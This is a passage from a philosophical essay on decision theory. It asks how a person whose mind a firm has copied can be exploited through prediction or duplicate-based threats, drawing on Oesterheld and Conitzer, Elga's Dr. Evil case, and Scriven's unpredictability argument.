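Oesterheld and Conitzer also add a step before the sale. On Monday, after making its prediction, the firm offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if Ada pays 20 cents. She can't commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday, and she expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. So she pays the 20 cents, though she could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

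The firm can do this even with a poor copy. If it predicts her choice between the boxes 55% of the time, it can put $2.10 in the box it expects her to leave. She still thinks she can pay a dollar for an even chance or better of getting $2.10, and the firm makes an average of 5.5 cents per sale. Most people are at least that predictable in simple games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

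Causal decision theory never gives Ada a positive reason to make herself unpredictable by tossing a coin, and the firm could leave both boxes empty whenever it sees her toss one. This weakens the reply, which causal theorists could make, that nobody can predict a rational agent this well. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, and that, in principle, a copy of any other deterministic agent would work as well. Another reply is that a theory of rational choice isn't meant for such odd situations, just as nobody judges a car by how it runs underwater, but this is little help to Ada because she is in such a situation.

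Some causal theorists amend the theory. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, judges options by what the agent believes at the moment of choice rather than before she starts deliberating. As soon as Ada leans toward the first box, she has reason to think it is empty, and the second looks better. If she leans toward buying nothing, both are probably full. Schwarz thinks she should stay undecided. If the firm can't foresee how her indecision will end, she has an even chance of picking a full box and gains 50 cents on average, which is better than refusing to buy. If the firm can foresee it, as it might well with a good copy of Ada, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitively better in that case to buy nothing, but he could also accept that the rules of rationality don't cover it.

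Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, appeals to risk aversion in a closely related problem that also has a safe third option. That appeal seems less promising when the boxes cost a dollar, because only someone extremely cautious about small sums would turn down an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss two further amendments to causal decision theory. On Tuesday, Ada could follow whatever plan looked best on Monday. This saves her the 20 cents, but it doesn't help if the firm makes only one offer. Or, instead of settling on exact probabilities, she could judge each box by the worst estimate she finds credible. She would then buy neither, because each might well be empty. They also consider replacing causal decision theory with its main rival, evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about her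 situation. On that theory, Ada sees from the start that any box she buys is probably empty.

So an Ada who knows how well the firm predicts her can protect herself by not buying, which costs her nothing. She might have to change how she reasons about such offers, but not her memories, fears or loyalties. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree only about a buyer who knows how accurate the firm is. If Ada thinks the firm is guessing, both tell her to buy, because a box with an even chance of holding $3 is worth more than the dollar it costs. She then loses 25 cents on average, however well she reasons.

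### When the original might be the copy

Knowing about a copy can also expose Ada to a new kind of pressure. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines Dr. Evil in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him in a message that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

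Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but he can't tell from anything he sees or remembers whether he is one. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and that he should surrender.

Elga supports these equal odds with a story about a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al, and if it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Either way, the person who wakes feels like Al. Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance. But he knows that he is Al only if the coin landed heads, and that otherwise he is the duplicate. His estimate for heads can stay at 10% only if he would have thought himself equally likely to be Al or the duplicate had the researchers woken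 both.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, call this argument circular. Suppose that, if both had woken, Al would have been 90% confident of being Al. When he learns that only one of them woke, the standard rule for updating probabilities says he should raise his estimate of heads from 10% to 50%: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). This is consistent, so the story can't prove that he must start from equal odds. Elga told them that the 10% figure could be a premise that is appealing in itself, but they don't find it appealing. They still think that equal odds are reasonable when there is no reason to favor either answer, and that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he wants to carry out his plan.

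Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the principle. Some philosophers think a person's evidence depends on her actual surroundings as well as on how things seem to her. On that view, the real Dr. Evil may have evidence that he is on the moon, which the duplicate lacks. Weatherson also shows that the principle gives strange results when there are infinitely many duplicates, because each must then give zero probability to being any particular one, though each is certainly one of them. He also objects that assigning equal odds treats ignorance as a known risk. Al had a good reason to give the coin a 10% chance of landing heads, but he may have no reason to put any number on his being the duplicate. This objection might not reassure Dr. Evil, since a chance he can't put a number on could still frighten him enough.

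A firm could try the same thing on Ada. Suppose it writes that it is running 999 copies of her, that each of them is reading this message, and that it will torment any copy that turns down $81,000. Ada thinks there is a 10% chance this is true. If it is, she is almost certainly one of the copies, so the chance that she is a copy is also about 10%. If she is the original, accepting costs her $19,000 in the first year. On these figures, she should accept if she would pay more than about $171,000 to avoid the torment (0.9 × $19,000 / 0.1). Sending her proof would help the firm more than running extra copies, which would gain it almost nothing unless the larger number itself made her more inclined to believe the story.

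The firm's stored copy of Ada has no memories of the past month, so if she remembers talking to her sister yesterday, she can't be that copy as it was saved. To run a copy with that memory, the firm would need a new backup, or it would have to simulate the whole month, including her sister. Ada can't tell from her own experience whether the firm has done either.

This pressure works only if the firm tells Ada about the copies. Committing to refuse threats would help her, because any copy taken afterward would refuse too. The firm would then gain nothing by sending the message, but if it carried out the threat anyway, 999 minds would be harmed because of her commitment.

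Elga notes that Dr. Evil could also have defended himself by filling his battlestation beforehand with hundreds of brains in the same mental state as his own, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. He would then think he was more likely to be one of those brains, and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and he could respond with millions. Elga is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race". For Ada, this defense would mean threatening to torture copies of herself, which is worse than taking the low salary.

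The same doubt changes the box offer. Suppose the firm predicts Ada's choice by running a copy of her through the sale. The copy's choice then determines which boxes the firm fills, so if Ada can't tell whether she is the copy, she can no longer assume that her choice doesn't affect what they contain. Suppose also that she thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the copy, cares only about the original's money, and expects the other Ada to buy one of the two boxes and to be equally likely to choose either. Because she reasons causally, she treats the other Ada's choice as unaffected by her own.

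| What Ada does | Original's average gain if she is the original | Original's average gain if she is the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a box | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Buys nothing | $0 | $2 | $1 |

If she is the copy and buys nothing, the firm fills both boxes, and the original makes $2 by buying either one. This gives a causal theorist a reason to decline, unless she expects the other Ada to decline too. In that case, buying a box gains $1 on average and declining gains nothing. Her doubt about whether she is the copy therefore removes the simple causal argument for buying, but doesn't give her a stable answer.

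### Trying to defy the prediction

Ada might instead try to prove the firm wrong. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that nobody can predict a person who cares more about defying the prediction than about any difference between her options, provided she knows what information the predictor has and can work out what follows from it before she chooses.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will turn left. She works this out and turns right. So the information either implied something false or implied nothing about her choice. Scriven claims that the predictor can't succeed even by keeping the prediction secret, because she can work it out without hearing it.

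In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Jane Richardson point out that this argument tacitly assumes both sides have enough computing power to finish their calculations. But the predictor has to work out what the avoider's calculations will lead her to do, while she has to reproduce his. Suppose each side can finish only if it has an hour more computing time than the other, which they can't both have. If the predictor has ten hours and the avoider eight, he finishes and she doesn't, so she never learns the prediction and he gets it right. If she has more time than he does, he can't finish and has to guess.

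So for any avoider there could be a predictor good enough to predict her, and for any predictor there could be an avoider who escapes him. Scriven wanted an avoider whom no predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson answer that, unless both sides can finish their calculations after all, such an avoider would have to be able to calculate forever, and they don't accept that this is possible even in principle.

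The firm is likely to win a contest of this kind against Ada. It decides when to make the offer, so it can run the copy for weeks beforehand and then give her a day to answer. If it has predicted that she will accept $81,000, she can prove it wrong only by turning down a job worth taking. And if she can't work out the real prediction and defies whatever prediction the firm tells her, it can get her to sign by claiming to know that she never will.

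If nobody tells Ada that the firm has a copy, Scriven's proof doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't know what information the firm has and can't work out its prediction. The encyclopedia article *Self-Prediction* makes a similar point about a predictor in a dungeon or on a distant planet, who can't spoil his own prediction as long as he can't reach the person before she decides.

Scriven allowed for such cases, but he expected a predictor who acted on secret information to give himself away, since the other person would notice his success and become more careful. He therefore advised anyone with such information to save it until it could bring a very large gain. A firm that took this advice wouldn't use its copy of Ada to gain $19,000 a year, but would bargain fairly over her salary and keep the file until she had something much more valuable to sell. Since the firm would treat her fairly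 until then, she would have no reason to look for a copy.
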